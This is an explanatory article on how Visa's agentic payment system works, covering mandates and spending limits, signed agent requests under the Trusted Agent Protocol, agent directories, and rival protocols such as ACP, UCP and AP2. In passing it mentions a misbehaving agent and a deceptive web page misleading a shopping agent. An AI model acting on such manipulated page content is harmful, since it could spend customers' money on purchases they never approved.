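The developer guide for the 2025 pilot has the fullest description of a purchase. In late November 2026, Visa still listed December 2025 as the guide's latest revision, and both revisions since the pilot's release only added set-up instructions for passkeys. Cybersource documents a software kit that uses the guide's requests, and says the last one notifies "the Intelligent Commerce Connect" of how the payment went. Connect therefore very likely follows the same sequence, although the kit already differs from the guide in places.

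### What a purchase instruction contains

The limits are in a part of the instruction called the mandate. Visa requires four items in each mandate and makes the others optional. For the guide's request for running shoes, a mandate could look like this, with the expiry time, identifier and quantity made up for illustration:

| Part of the mandate | Required? | Running shoes example |
|---|---|---|
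| Description | Yes | Men's black running shoes, size 10.5, rated positively |
| Decline threshold | Yes | 150.00, USD |
| Expiry time | Yes | 1798761600 (midnight UTC at the end of 31 December 2026) |
| Identifier | Yes | shoes-001 |
| Preferred merchant | No | Left blank |
| Quantity | No | 1 |

The expiry time is in Unix format, which counts the seconds since the start of 1970. The name "decline threshold" implies that a payment above the amount should fail. There is no field for a lower amount above which the agent should ask first. A customer who wants the agent to buy freely up to $50 and ask above that would need the agent's own software to enforce the rule.

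Cybersource's *Class*, a reference page for programmers, lists two optional fields missing from the guide, one for a description of the merchant's category and one for the matching category code. A category could limit an agent to shoe shops without naming a particular shop. According to the same page, the business assigns the mandate's identifier and must not reuse it once the mandate changes. Otherwise, "shoes-001" could mean a $150 limit on Monday and a $1,000 limit on Tuesday. But Visa's sample update in the guide cuts a limit from $10,000 to $100 and keeps the old identifier.

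The instruction can also include how often a purchase repeats. Visa's sample is for a weekly purchase with a threshold of $10,000, but it's unclear from the sample whether the threshold applies to each payment or to all of them together. A $150 limit on a weekly grocery order could therefore allow $150 in total, or $150 a week, which is up to $7,800 a year.

Another optional field, the "consumer prompt", seems intended for the customer's own words, though Visa's sample text, "Authorize payment to Best Buy", reads more like an approval button's label. If a business leaves it out, Visa receives only the agent's version of the request.

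One instruction can hold several mandates, each with its own threshold, but the instruction has no field for an overall limit. Another of the guide's examples is a list of school supplies for under $100 in total. The business would have to put the whole list into one mandate, or divide the $100 among the items before it knows their prices.

### The requests in order

A purchase involves up to six kinds of request to Visa, plus the payment itself. Suppose a shop runs the agent on its own website, as the pilot assumes, and the customer ends up buying shoes for a total of $145.64:

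| Step | Main data sent | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Enrol the card | Card reference, email address, phone number, country, device details | PENDING, then ACTIVE after an identity check |
| Initiate the purchase | The mandate, card reference, device details, result and time of the identity check | An instruction ID |
| Update, if the customer changes something | Instruction ID, revised mandate, result and time of a check | The same instruction ID |
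| Cancel, if the customer gives up | Instruction ID, device details, result of a check, passkey reference | The same instruction ID |
| Retrieve payment credentials | Instruction ID, card reference, the agent's transaction reference, the shop's name, country and web address, 145.64, USD | The payment credential |
| Pay | The credential and 145.64, USD, through the shop's payment system | The issuer approves or declines |
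| Confirm | Instruction ID, transaction reference, the shop's details, 145.64, USD | COMPLETED |

Enrolment happens once per card. The other steps belong to a particular purchase.

### From the request to a choice of shoes

Once the card is active, the customer logs in, types the request and verifies their identity. The agent sends the mandate, and Visa replies with the instruction ID, which the business must save for every later step. The issuer hasn't approved any payment yet.

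According to Cybersource, Visa can also reply PENDING if the cardholder still has to authenticate. It can give the same reply when the agent updates or cancels the instruction or retrieves the credential, so it can require another check late in the purchase.

The agent writes the mandate, and the documented flow has no step in which the customer reads it. If the agent mistakenly wrote size 10 or a limit of $1,500, any later check would use the wrong value. Basis Theory, which stores card data for other businesses and connects their agents to Visa Intelligent Commerce, partly addresses this problem. Its *Agentic Credentials for Purchases* says that each instruction requires a passkey approval, and that the prompt shows the customer either the description or the merchant's name. The document's example description is "plan and book a trip to Europe", with a limit of $500, and that description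 would fit almost any travel purchase.

The agent now shows the shoes it has found. Suppose two pairs match, at $129 and $139, with sales tax of 8.25% and untaxed shipping of $6:

- **The $129 pair:** $129.00 + $10.64 tax + $6.00 shipping = $145.64, which is $4.36 under the limit.
- **The $139 pair:** $139.00 + $11.47 tax + $6.00 shipping = $156.47, which is $6.47 over it.

Both listed prices are below $150, so an agent that checked only those would offer a pair the customer can't buy within the limit. With this tax and shipping, the highest listed price that fits within the limit is about $133.

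This assumes that the threshold applies to the total, which Visa doesn't state. That reading is more likely, because the agent must send the total when it retrieves the credential, while the subtotal, tax and shipping are optional. Visa's sample request doesn't show which reading is correct, because it uses $100 as a clear placeholder for the total, the subtotal and the tax.

In the documented flow, the customer then picks the shoes and chooses one of their enrolled cards. The agent only searches and handles the payment. A customer who sees a total of $156.47 can reject it without Visa's help, so the limit is mainly a safeguard against a mistake or a misbehaving agent. At Juspay, where the instruction comes after these choices, the mandate could give the exact total instead of a ceiling. The limit matters far more when an agent chooses alone, as in Visa's example of a hotel booking with a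 $500 limit.

The customer chooses a card near the end, even though the agent already had to name one when it registered the instruction. If the customer picks a different card, the agent probably has to update the instruction, since Cybersource lists switching cards as one reason for an update.

### Changing or cancelling the instruction

If the customer prefers the $139 pair, the agent can raise the limit to $160 with an update. As with the original instruction, the business has to report an identity check. This matters because a limit would barely restrict an agent that could raise it without the customer. But Visa doesn't say whether the check has to be new.

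The agent must include the passkey reference to cancel a purchase, although the reference is optional when it initiates or updates one. Visa gives no reason. A customer who has lost their phone and wants to stop an agent might need the phone to cancel, although suspending the token would also block the payment. Cybersource describes cancellation as a step the agent takes before using the payment credentials. After that, the customer would need a refund.

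### Retrieving the credential and paying

Suppose the customer keeps the original limit and chooses the $129 pair. The agent sends the total and the shop's details under the instruction ID. It can also send the product's name, web address, quantity and unit price, the delivery address, the shop's refund policy, and extra labels with values, such as "color" and "red". It could send "size" and "10.5" this way, but it doesn't have to.

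The guide's sample reply has the status COMPLETED, which can only refer to the request, since nobody has paid yet. Cybersource describes a fuller reply, a signed package of encrypted payment credentials that the merchant's payment processor uses to complete the transaction.

The payment takes place outside these requests, through the shop's usual payment system. The issuer can still decline the payment despite a valid instruction, for example if the customer has reached their credit limit.

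The process differs when the shop and the agent belong to separate companies. In *Visa VIC vs UCP*, Karkusha examined sample code that Visa published for a shopping agent. In this code, the shop's server asks for a card number, expiry date and security code at checkout, and the agent's software supplies them only at that point. Visa generates the security code for the agent's credential, so it is not the one printed on the customer's card. This would explain how an agent can pay through an ordinary checkout form.

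### Who compares the total with the limit

Three parties could stop the purchase of the $139 pair: the agent's company before it asks for a credential, Visa when the request arrives, or the issuer when it receives the payment. Visa's documents suggest that Visa would stop it, but they leave out the details a developer would need to rely on that check.

In its overview of Visa Intelligent Commerce, Visa promises to match each credential request to the instruction, and each payment to the credential request. Visa should therefore refuse a request for a $156.47 credential before the shop receives anything. If the agent got a credential for $145.64 and the shop tried to charge $156.47, Visa should catch the difference when it compares the payment with the credential request. Nawrocki's account of Connect is consistent with this.

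But the overview describes a product still in development, and the pilot guide is less clear. Visa explains in the guide that registering the instruction lets the Visa Acceptance Platform verify that the agent is following the customer's intent. The guide doesn't describe a check of the total against the threshold when the agent sends it, and lists no error message for a total above the threshold. A developer couldn't tell from the guide whether a request for $156.47 would fail, or what the failure would look like.

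Karkusha also concluded from sample code for an agent that Visa enforces the mandate. This is limited evidence, because the code shows what the agent sends to Visa, not what Visa's servers do with it. Karkusha builds software for a competing protocol, but the two accounts agree on this point.

At least one company, Basis Theory, checks spending limits itself. *Payment Credentials* describes its allowance, a spending limit that each of the agent's credentials draws on. Basis Theory refuses a request for more than the remaining amount, with the error ALLOWANCE_AMOUNT_EXCEEDED, and also refuses a request in the wrong currency. The same allowance can cover credentials from Visa, Mastercard and the payment company Stripe, so Basis Theory needs a common limit whatever each network does. Its check therefore doesn't prove that Visa lacks one.

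The allowance also limits repeat purchases. After the agent retrieves a credential for $145.64, only $4.36 of the $150 remains, so it can't buy a second pair. Visa doesn't say whether its own threshold works this way. If the threshold applies to each request separately, an agent could retrieve two credentials for $145.64 each and spend $291.28 under one $150 instruction.

Basis Theory shows the credential only once and doesn't store it. If the connection drops and the agent loses the reply, the allowance has still shrunk to $4.36, because issuing a credential reduces it whether or not a payment follows. The customer may then have to approve a new allowance, although nobody has charged the card.

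The issuer is the least likely of the three to compare the total with the limit. It receives a request for $145.64 and decides whether to approve it, but neither the guide nor the overview describes Visa sending the issuer the customer's $150 limit. Visa also didn't list the mandate among the extra token data it announced in June 2026.

Visa also doesn't say how closely the final charge has to match the credential. If shipping costs $8 instead of $6, the total becomes $147.64, which is within the customer's limit but more than the amount the agent requested. A strict check would decline this purchase even though the customer had allowed it, while a loose check would let shops add small charges that nobody had approved. The same question applies to orders sent in several parcels, since the shop may charge for each parcel separately.

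Visa may have settled some of this in its rules. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) describes a framework that Visa released on 18 April 2026 for automated purchases based on criteria set in advance. The guide's last listed revision is four months older, so it doesn't reflect those rules. The best reading of the public developer documents alone is that Visa checks the limit when the agent retrieves the credential, and that a careful agent company also checks it beforehand.

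### Limits a computer can and can't check

The amount is the easiest limit to enforce, once everyone agrees on what it includes. Visa can compare a charge of 145.64 with a limit of 150.00 without knowing anything about the shoes being bought. The currency is also easy to check, unless a foreign shop charges in its own currency and the exchange rate changes between the order and the payment.

A time limit is nearly as easy to enforce. Visa can refuse to issue a credential after the mandate expires, but one that the agent retrieved just before the deadline could still work afterwards. In Visa's sample, the cryptogram is valid for a week, so an agent that retrieved one on the evening of 31 December might still be able to pay in January. Basis Theory sets each credential to expire when the mandate or the cryptogram does, whichever is earlier, which should close the gap if the network also enforces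 that expiry time.

Limits on the merchant are harder to enforce. The agent's description of a shop has to be matched to the acquirer's identifier, and the mandate's field is for a *preferred* merchant. Cybersource defines this as the user's preference, which suggests that the mandate doesn't forbid buying elsewhere. Basis Theory is stricter. If the cardholder approved an allowance for a particular merchant, the agent can't name any merchant when it requests a credential, even the same one.

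Checking quantity, colour and size depends on the product data. A computer can compare "black" with "black", but the mandate gives colour and size only in its free-text description, not in separate fields. Somebody has to extract the requirements from that text and match them to the shop's labels, which may use British sizes or call black "onyx". A language model could do this fairly well, but the result would be less certain than a comparison of two numbers.

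"Rated positively" has no precise definition, so the agent has to decide whether 4.1 stars is enough, whether 12 reviews are too few, and whether to trust the shop's own reviews. A business could turn the phrase into a rule, such as at least 4 stars from at least 50 buyers, and ask the customer to approve it. A computer could then check whether a product meets the rule, but the rule would still be the business's interpretation of what the customer meant.

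A clear limit can also miss part of the cost, because it covers only the payment that the agent makes. In the guide's third example, a customer wants a morning flight from Austin to Chicago for no more than $350 and needs to check a bag. If the ticket costs $330 and the airline charges $40 for the bag at the airport, the trip costs $370 even though the agent stayed within its limit.

### What the final confirmation adds

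After the payment, the agent sends Visa the total, the shop's details and its transaction reference under the same instruction ID. Visa's guide describes this as verifying that the purchase is complete, after which the agent can tell the customer. Cybersource says the agent notifies Connect of the outcome and Connect acknowledges the message, which fits the data better because the agent supplies the outcome. The issuer has already approved or declined the payment by then, so the confirmation can't stop an overcharge.

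The agent's report lets Visa connect the payment to the earlier records. Visa can see that the customer asked for shoes under $150, that the agent retrieved a credential for $145.64, and that the agent reported a payment of $145.64 at the same shop. According to Cybersource, the report can also include the payment's status, approval codes, products and tracking details, which could help if the customer later disputes the charge.

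After the confirmation, a business can also report a refund, a chargeback or fraud, and can mark the mandate as complete, according to Basis Theory's *Credentials*, which documents an older service that the company is replacing. Basis Theory forwards these reports to Visa. Visa could then infer from a completed mandate that the customer has their shoes and the agent has no reason to buy again, but only if the business reports it. Mastercard and Stripe have no equivalent, so a purchase through them may leave a less detailed record.

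The guide's sample reply to a confirmation also contains a "signed payload" in the JSON Web Signature format. Anyone with the signer's public key can check who signed the data and whether it has changed since. If the payload included the total and the time, the shop couldn't change them later without detection. But the signature wouldn't show that the agent had reported the purchase correctly.

Visa doesn't explain who signs the payload or what it contains, and it may not be a receipt. Cybersource puts a signed payload in the reply to the request for credentials, and mentions only an acknowledgement after the confirmation. The guide's sample reply to the request for credentials contains no credential, so Visa may have printed the signed payload under the wrong request. A business that wants evidence of the whole purchase would therefore be wise to keep its own copies of the customer's words,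 the mandate and each reply.

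## How a merchant tells a genuine agent from other automated traffic

A valid token and a $150 limit don't help an agent that can't get past the shop's bot filter. Filters have traditionally relied on the visitor's IP address and its user agent. The user agent is a line of text in which the visiting software identifies itself, so any scraper can call itself ChatGPT. Software can fake both the user agent and the IP address, according to Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce*, published by Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters website traffic.

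A merchant can't reliably identify an agent by its behaviour either. Visa says that agents' purchases often match the patterns that older fraud systems block. For instance, an agent that opens 20 pages of running shoes in a few seconds looks much like a program copying prices. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed 30 agents and found that six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers on home or local connections. Only one of the 30, ChatGPT Agent, signed its web requests so that a site could verify who had sent them.

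Visa developed the Trusted Agent Protocol with Cloudflare to make such signatures standard for shopping agents. It is one of the four protocols that Connect supports.

### What the agent signs

An agent opens a page by sending the shop's server an HTTP request, a short message that names the site and the page. The protocol uses HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard for signing parts of the request. It also builds on Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard that uses these signatures to identify bots. As with a passkey, a private key creates the signature and a public key checks it. The private key belongs to the agent, and Visa lists the public key in a directory.

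The agent adds two headers, or lines of data, to its request. One describes the signature and the other contains it. For a page of running shoes, the signed information could look like this, with the shop and the times made up:

| Part | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Site | shoes.example | Prevents reuse at another shop |
| Page | /mens/black-runner | Prevents reuse on another page |
| Created and expires | 10:00 and 10:08 | Limits how long the signature works |
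| Nonce | A long random string | Prevents a second use |
| Key ID | The reference for the agent's public key | Shows which key to check with |
| Algorithm | Ed25519 | Names the signing method |
| Tag | agent-browser-auth | Shows that the agent is browsing; agent-payer-auth means that it is paying |

The agent combines these parts into a text called the signature base and signs it. If anyone changes a single character, the signature no longer matches. A thief therefore can't reuse a signature made for one shop at another, or turn permission to browse into permission to pay.

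In an experimental guide for merchants, Cloudflare makes each signature valid for eight minutes. A copied request might arrive within that time, so the shop also keeps a list of the nonces it has seen and refuses any repeats. It can delete each nonce once the signature expires. This only works if signatures expire quickly, so the guide's tests also reject any that are valid for too long.

Developers should be careful with published examples. The sample request from Lohe and Allen has a one-hour window, and its general tag, "web-bot-auth", would fail the tag check they describe further down the same page.

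### What the merchant learns

The Trusted Agent Protocol has three layers, according to the home page of Cloudflare's toolkit for merchants. The Agent Recognition Signature identifies the agent and shows whether it is browsing or paying. The Consumer Recognition Object describes the customer, and the Agentic Payment Container holds payment data.

If the customer consents, the agent can pass on an email address, phone number, loyalty number or payment account reference, according to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), the introduction to its sample code. The shop could then recognise a returning customer, fill in the delivery form and add loyalty points. The agent sends these details as query parameters, the part of a web address after the question mark. The signature covers them, so nobody can change them unnoticed. But web servers often log full web addresses, so a shop may unintentionally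 store customers' email addresses in its logs.

Cloudflare's sample order for a pair of headphones includes the delivery address and, for payment, a network token with its expiry date, a cryptogram and the token requestor ID. Unlike an ordinary checkout form, this format has room for a full cryptogram. The sample also includes the indicator 05, which on a Visa card means that the cardholder passed a check, but the data is invented, so it can't show which indicator real agent payments carry.

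In PYMNTS's *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar*, Visa's Rubail Birwadker said the signature can include spending limits, merchant categories and timing. But Cloudflare's list of checks doesn't include a spending limit, so a merchant shouldn't assume that a valid signature means the price is within the customer's budget.

### One signed request from arrival to acceptance

Suppose the agent has chosen the $129 shoes and sends a signed request to the checkout page at 10:00. The merchant's main task, according to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, is to rebuild the signature base and check it with the agent's public key. If the shop uses Cloudflare, Cloudflare can do this before the request reaches the shop's server. Lohe and Allen list seven checks:

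1. Cloudflare confirms that both signature headers are present.
2. It reads the key ID and fetches the public key from the directory, unless it already has a copy.
3. It confirms that the current time is between the created and expiry times.
4. It checks that nobody has recently used the nonce.
5. It checks the tag, which at checkout should be the one for paying.
6. It rebuilds the signature base from the request it received.
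7. It verifies the signature with the public key.

If the request passes, the shop's server reads the order and gives the token and cryptogram to its usual payment processor, much as it would for Apple Pay. The issuer can still decline the $145.64 payment.

If a thief copies the request and sends the copy at 10:03, it fails the nonce check, and if he sends it at 10:09, it fails the time check. An agent that tries to pay with a browsing tag fails the fifth check, and one with an unknown key fails the second. Cloudflare's toolkit records the reason for each refusal, which helps a merchant distinguish an attack from an error such as a wrongly set clock.

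Before verifying a request's signature, Cloudflare checks whether the request's nonce has already been used. It records the nonce as used only after the signature passes, because otherwise an attacker could send a forged request with a copied nonce and cause the genuine request to fail.

Merchants can refuse unsigned requests, send them to the ordinary bot filter, or let them through during a trial. Cloudflare expects merchants to require signatures at checkout first and remain lenient on product pages for longer.

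Birwadker told VentureBeat in October 2025 that the protocol was "no-code functionality" for merchants, but Cloudflare's guide sets out a four-week rollout and says that enrolling with Visa Intelligent Commerce takes the longest. Cloudflare also found that the specification is ambiguous about one setting for RSA signatures, so its toolkit tries two values. Lohe and Allen said Cloudflare was creating a managed rule, which would be closer to what Birwadker described. A site owner could switch it on to let all agents registered with Visa or Mastercard past the site's other bot defences.

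### Who admits an agent and how it can lose access

Visa decides which agents join. According to VentureBeat, they are vetted for trust and reliability, and each approved agent gets its own signature key. Visa's developer documentation also requires agents to register with the Visa Agent Registry Service. Visa uses this registration to check an agent's signature when it requests a payment credential, so the agent's identity matters then as well as when it visits the shop.

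To set up a company as a token requestor, Visa asks for its legal name, website, location, contact email, and either a business number or identifiers from its acquirer. These details help Visa find the company if something goes wrong, but reveal little about how well its agent behaves. Visa may examine the agent's behaviour elsewhere in the process, but the guide lists no standards for it.

An agent company can also join through an intermediary that holds one token requestor ID for many agents. The intermediary labels each request with the company it is acting for, so Visa can tell the companies apart if the labels are correct.

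Visa's guide explains how to join but not how Visa removes an agent. The obvious method would be to delete the agent's public key from the directory, but the change could take time to reach shops. Cloudflare stores copies of public keys for as long as the directory allows, and keeps using them if it can't reach the directory. Storing keys for longer lets shops keep verifying agents during an outage, but it also means a removed agent could pass the check for longer.

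Visa can also stop the agent by withholding payment credentials. If it no longer recognises the agent's registration, it should refuse any new request for a credential, even while some shops still accept the old key. If the agent has already retrieved a credential, Visa or the issuer could suspend the token.

### The directory of June 2026 and Visa CLI

On 10 June 2026, Visa announced an Agentic Directory of agents and merchants that it has verified as legitimate. Including merchants is useful because agents can encounter fraudulent shops. An agent that finds half-price running shoes on an unfamiliar site could check the directory before sending a payment credential. The directory might also help Visa match a shop's web address to its acquirer's identifier, though Visa didn't mention this use.

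The announcement didn't specify the number of entries in the directory, the criteria for inclusion, or how the directory relates to the Agent Registry Service. The same release introduced Agent Score, which, despite its name, rates merchants' websites on how easily agents can use them.

Visa has since used the directory for agents run by individuals. In June it demonstrated an early tool that let agents pay for digital services from a command line, a text window where programmers type instructions. PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) reports that Cuy Sheffield, head of Visa Crypto Labs, announced a new version of the agent wallet Visa CLI on 22 November. The new version lets people verify an agent with a Visa card and have the agent earn OUSD, a digital currency designed to hold a steady value (a stablecoin), for creative tasks.

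Faisal (2026), in *Visa Launches an Agent Wallet That Lets AI Agents Earn Stablecoins*, describes the verification:

1. An eligible US cardholder enters their card details, which a separate vault handles. Visa receives a token instead of the card number.
2. The cardholder completes a one-time-code check with their bank.
3. Visa registers the agent's public key in its Agent Directory, under the Trusted Agent Protocol.

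Businesses can then confirm that a request came from a registered agent. The card check lets people without a company register, but it is weaker evidence than a company review. It shows that somebody had the card details and the bank's code, but almost nothing about the quality of the agent's software. A merchant would want to know whether a key belongs to a vetted shopping service or to an individual who passed a card check, and it's unclear whether the directory shows this.

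### What a valid signature can't show

A valid signature on a page request shows that someone with a registered private key recently signed that request. It normally identifies the agent's operator, unless someone has stolen the key. It doesn't prove that an AI model is involved, because a simple script can also use an authenticated agent identity, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out. A merchant may not mind, as long as the customer and the payment are genuine.

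Copied agents are a more practical problem. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that an operator can copy an agent and its key indefinitely, and that the copies are cryptographically identical. If one of a thousand copies starts placing bad orders, a shop that blocks the key also blocks the other 999.

Visa says in its introduction to the sample code that merchants can verify an agent "has the user's permission to act". The agent's signature alone is weak evidence of this, because it is made with the agent's key and none of Cloudflare's seven checks involves the customer's passkey. While an agent is browsing, the merchant mostly has to trust that the operator has a customer. The evidence is better at payment, because Visa issues the credential under the customer's registered instruction.

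The signature also can't show whether a deceptive web page has misled the agent. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) makes this criticism of related systems from Mastercard and Coinbase, which authenticate the parties but don't inspect what the agent reads on the merchant's page.

A missing signature is even weaker evidence of an agent's intentions. Many browsing agents don't identify themselves, and *FP-Agent* (2026) concludes that voluntary signing is ineffective against them. The survey that found one signing agent among 30 covered 2025, so more may sign now. But a shop that refuses every unsigned visitor would still risk turning away real customers' agents.

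### Should a card network keep the register?

Visa argues that merchants need one standard instead of a separate integration with every AI platform. Birwadker warned that not having one would lead to fragmentation and closed systems. He calls Visa's approach "know your agent", and wants it to link an authenticated customer to the agent, its payment credential and the limits of its authority. A card network is well placed to do this because it already issues the tokens. Stephanie Cohen, chief strategy officer of Cloudflare, which helped develop the protocol, called it a vital step in a statement in Visa's launch release.

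VentureBeat objected that the protocol effectively lets Visa control which agents merchants can easily trust. Visa could favour large technology companies over startups, or come under pressure to block competitors' agents. Birwadker didn't give the approval criteria or say whether Visa charges for approval. Visa also declined to say how many agents it had approved or how long vetting took.

Signed requests don't require a central register. With Web Bot Auth, an operator can publish its public key on its own web domain, as *terms.txt* (2026) explains. A startup could identify itself this way without Visa's approval. On 1 September 2026, the working group on the method at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, adopted the draft by Meunier and Major (2026), *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*.

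A key on a company's own domain proves only that the company controls the domain. A fraudster can buy a domain cheaply and sign every request correctly. Someone still has to judge whether each operator is honest, and a small shoe shop can't investigate hundreds of operators. This is a strong case for registers of vetted operators, but it doesn't follow that Visa should run the only one.

Merchants already have some choice of directory. Mastercard has its own, and its tests for merchants cover similar signatures for the agent, customer and payment. American Express also plans to build on Web Bot Auth. Merchants can set Cloudflare's toolkit to accept keys from several issuers, so a shop could still admit an agent that Visa rejects if another directory lists it.

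That agent still could not get a payment credential from Visa Intelligent Commerce. The gatekeeper objection is strongest here because Visa controls both recognition under its protocol and access to its tokens for agents. If Visa published its admission criteria, its fees and an appeals process, outsiders could check whether it treats competitors and startups fairly.

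## Four agent protocols behind one connection, and product catalogues

Once a shop has recognised an agent, the two still have to agree on what the agent is buying, where to send it and how to pay. Several companies have published rules for this, and a shop that wants orders from every agent might have to support them all. Visa promises that Connect handles four protocols through one integration:

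- **Trusted Agent Protocol:** proves an agent's identity to a website.
- **Machine Payments Protocol (MPP):** lets software pay for an online service, such as a single database search, at the moment it uses it.
- **Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP):** lets an agent fill a basket at a shop and complete the checkout.
- **Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP):** covers the whole shopping process, from searching a catalogue to recording a refund.

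These protocols compete only in part. A shop could recognise an agent through Visa's protocol and then take its order through ACP or UCP. ACP and UCP do compete at the checkout, but they share backers. Stripe helped create both ACP and MPP and sits on UCP's governing council.

### Machine Payments Protocol: paying for a service

Stripe and Tempo Labs published MPP on 18 March 2026, according to API Evangelist, three weeks before Visa unveiled Connect. The protocol uses the web status code 402 "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved about thirty years ago but never defined. *The "Payment" HTTP Authentication Scheme* (Ryan, Moxey and colleagues, 2026) describes how a server can use the code to require payment before it sends what was requested.

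Suppose a shopping agent wants a report on running shoes from a service that charges five cents. Cloudflare's *MPP (Machine Payments Protocol)* gives the order of messages:

1. The agent requests the report.
2. The service replies with the 402 code and a Challenge, which contains the payment details.
3. The agent makes or authorises the payment.
4. The agent repeats its request, this time with a Credential as proof of payment.
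5. The service sends the report and a receipt.

The exchange has no basket or delivery address, and the agent doesn't need an account with the service. The core specification leaves the payment method open, and separate drafts cover cards, stablecoins and other methods. Cloudflare lists card payments through Stripe, while the software company Zuplo says they run through Stripe and Visa. MPP also works over the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools, so a model can pay each time it uses an outside tool.

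The Credential is evidence about the payment, but nothing in these five messages shows that a person approved the payment. That may be acceptable for five cents, but an agent could make thousands of such requests in an hour, so a customer would need a spending limit outside this exchange. Connect's spend controls could provide one, though Visa hasn't described how they apply to MPP.

MPP is still a draft. The current version, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force in September 2026, expires on 13 March 2027 unless it is renewed or replaced.

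### Agentic Commerce Protocol: one order for running shoes

According to Rijo's *Explaining UCP* (2026), OpenAI and Stripe published ACP on 29 September 2025 together with Instant Checkout, which lets people buy inside ChatGPT. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* now lists Meta as a third creator. The messages below come from OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, whose sample uses version 2025-09-12. Stripe links to a version from April 2026, so some details may have changed.

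The customer again wants the $129 shoes, with $10.64 in tax and $6 for shipping:

1. **Create:** OpenAI sends the shop the product's ID, a quantity of 1 and, if it has one, the delivery address. The shop replies with the price, tax, delivery options and total.
2. **Update:** If the customer picks faster delivery, OpenAI sends the change and the shop returns the whole cart with a new total.
3. **Delegate payment:** OpenAI sends the customer's payment details to the shop's payment provider or token vault, which returns a single-use token.
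4. **Complete:** OpenAI sends the token to the shop. The shop charges $145.64 through its usual payment provider and creates the order.
5. **Follow up:** The shop notifies OpenAI when it ships, cancels or refunds the order.

The customer authorises the payment by clicking "Buy", and the token limits what the shop can charge. According to the payments company Eco, the token comes with a maximum amount, a currency, an expiry time, a merchant and a checkout session. These restrictions resemble the ones Visa puts on network tokens, but here the payment provider sets and enforces them.

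Under ACP, OpenAI identifies itself with a key that the shop recognises, and the shop has to pass OpenAI's tests before it can take orders. The shop remains the seller, so it handles delivery and returns.

### Universal Commerce Protocol: the same order

Google launched UCP on 11 January 2026 with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart as co-developers. Visa and Mastercard were among its endorsers. According to Rijo, Google's engineers pointed out that without a shared protocol, fifty AI platforms and fifty retailers would need 2,500 separate connections. With one, each company could build its side once.

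A UCP shop publishes a profile at a fixed address on its website, listing the functions it supports and the ways it accepts payment. The agent includes a link to its own profile in its request. The shop compares the two profiles and selects the newest version of each function that both support. If they have no version of a function in common, they can't use it.

According to the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) documentation, any agent with a published profile can approach any shop without registering first. The profile can also contain public keys for the same kind of signature that the Trusted Agent Protocol uses. UCP therefore does part of what that protocol does, but a key in a self-published profile doesn't show that anyone has vetted the agent.

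To buy the running shoes, the agent can search the shop's catalogue, fill a cart and open a checkout session. The session is "incomplete" until the shop has what it needs, such as a delivery address, and then becomes "ready_for_complete". Shopify explains that a third status, "requires_escalation", means the customer must finish the purchase on the shop's own site, using a link the shop provides.

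Each way to pay, such as Google Pay or Shop Pay, has a set of technical rules that UCP calls a payment handler. The agent's platform picks a handler that the shop accepts, gets a token or encrypted card data from the wallet provider, and passes it to the shop. The shop then charges the $145.64 through its own processor. The wallet provider is responsible for authenticating the customer.

### The Agent Payments Protocol, which Visa's list omits

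UCP has an optional extension for cases where the shop wants stronger proof of what the customer approved. It uses Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and works like this:

1. The shop signs the complete order, including the price.
2. The agent's platform checks that signature before it shows the order to the customer.
3. When the customer consents, the platform creates two signed records. The Checkout Mandate covers what the customer agreed to buy, and the Payment Mandate covers the use of a particular payment credential for it.
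4. The shop checks the Checkout Mandate, and the payment processor checks the Payment Mandate.

AP2 and Visa use the word "mandate" for different things. Visa's mandate describes the goods and sets a maximum, such as $150. AP2's Checkout Mandate contains a hash, a short code calculated from the exact text of the shop's signed order. If the shop raised shipping from $6 to $8, the hash would no longer match the order, even though the total would still be under $150.

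This would help with a weakness in Visa's passkey checks, since Visa can't learn from them what the agent's page displayed. With AP2, the shop has evidence that the customer's approval was for a particular order of particular shoes. That evidence still depends on the platform showing the customer the order honestly.

AP2 also supports agents that buy while the customer is away. Its *Checkout Mandate* defines limits on which merchants the agent can use and which items it can buy. The merchant limit is binding, whereas Visa's documents describe only a "preferred" merchant.

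Visa named UCP in its launch release but left out AP2, and didn't explain why. Visa may have thought it unnecessary to list AP2, since UCP includes it as an extension. Another possibility is that Connect processes UCP orders without AP2, because a shop that doesn't offer the extension can still use the ordinary checkout. In that case, the shop would have no Checkout Mandate to produce in a dispute. Both explanations are inferences, and a merchant that wants this evidence should ask Visa.

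The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) documentation gives two names for the AP2 extension. The overview calls it dev.ucp.shopping.ap2_mandate, while the extension's own page calls it dev.ucp.common.payment.ap2_mandate. The two names may belong to different versions. But software looks for an exact match, so a shop using one name and an agent using the other would carry on without AP2, even though both support it.

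### What a translation layer has to map

Connect doesn't merge the standards, as TechInformed notes, so it has to translate between them. Visa hasn't published how the translation works, so this account of it is inferred from the protocols' own documents. A shop has little reason to turn ACP orders into UCP orders. It needs both in the form that its own order system uses, and Connect would have to reconcile these differences:

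| Part of the order | ACP | UCP | What Connect would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | Product ID and quantity; "ready_for_payment" when complete | Product ID and quantity; "ready_for_complete" when complete | Match product IDs and statuses |
| Price | 14564, in cents | 14564, in cents | Copy it |
| Address | One field for the full name | Separate first and last names | Split or join the name |
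| Credential | A token from the shop's payment provider | A token or encrypted data from a wallet | Send it to a company that can use it |
| Refund | A positive amount, returned to the card or as store credit | A negative amount, with the item, time and reason | Change the sign and match the details |

Prices should be simple to handle because both protocols use whole cents, but one of OpenAI's samples gives a 30-cent tax as "0.30" in the list of totals and as 30 elsewhere. Software that expected cents throughout would read "0.30" as less than a cent.

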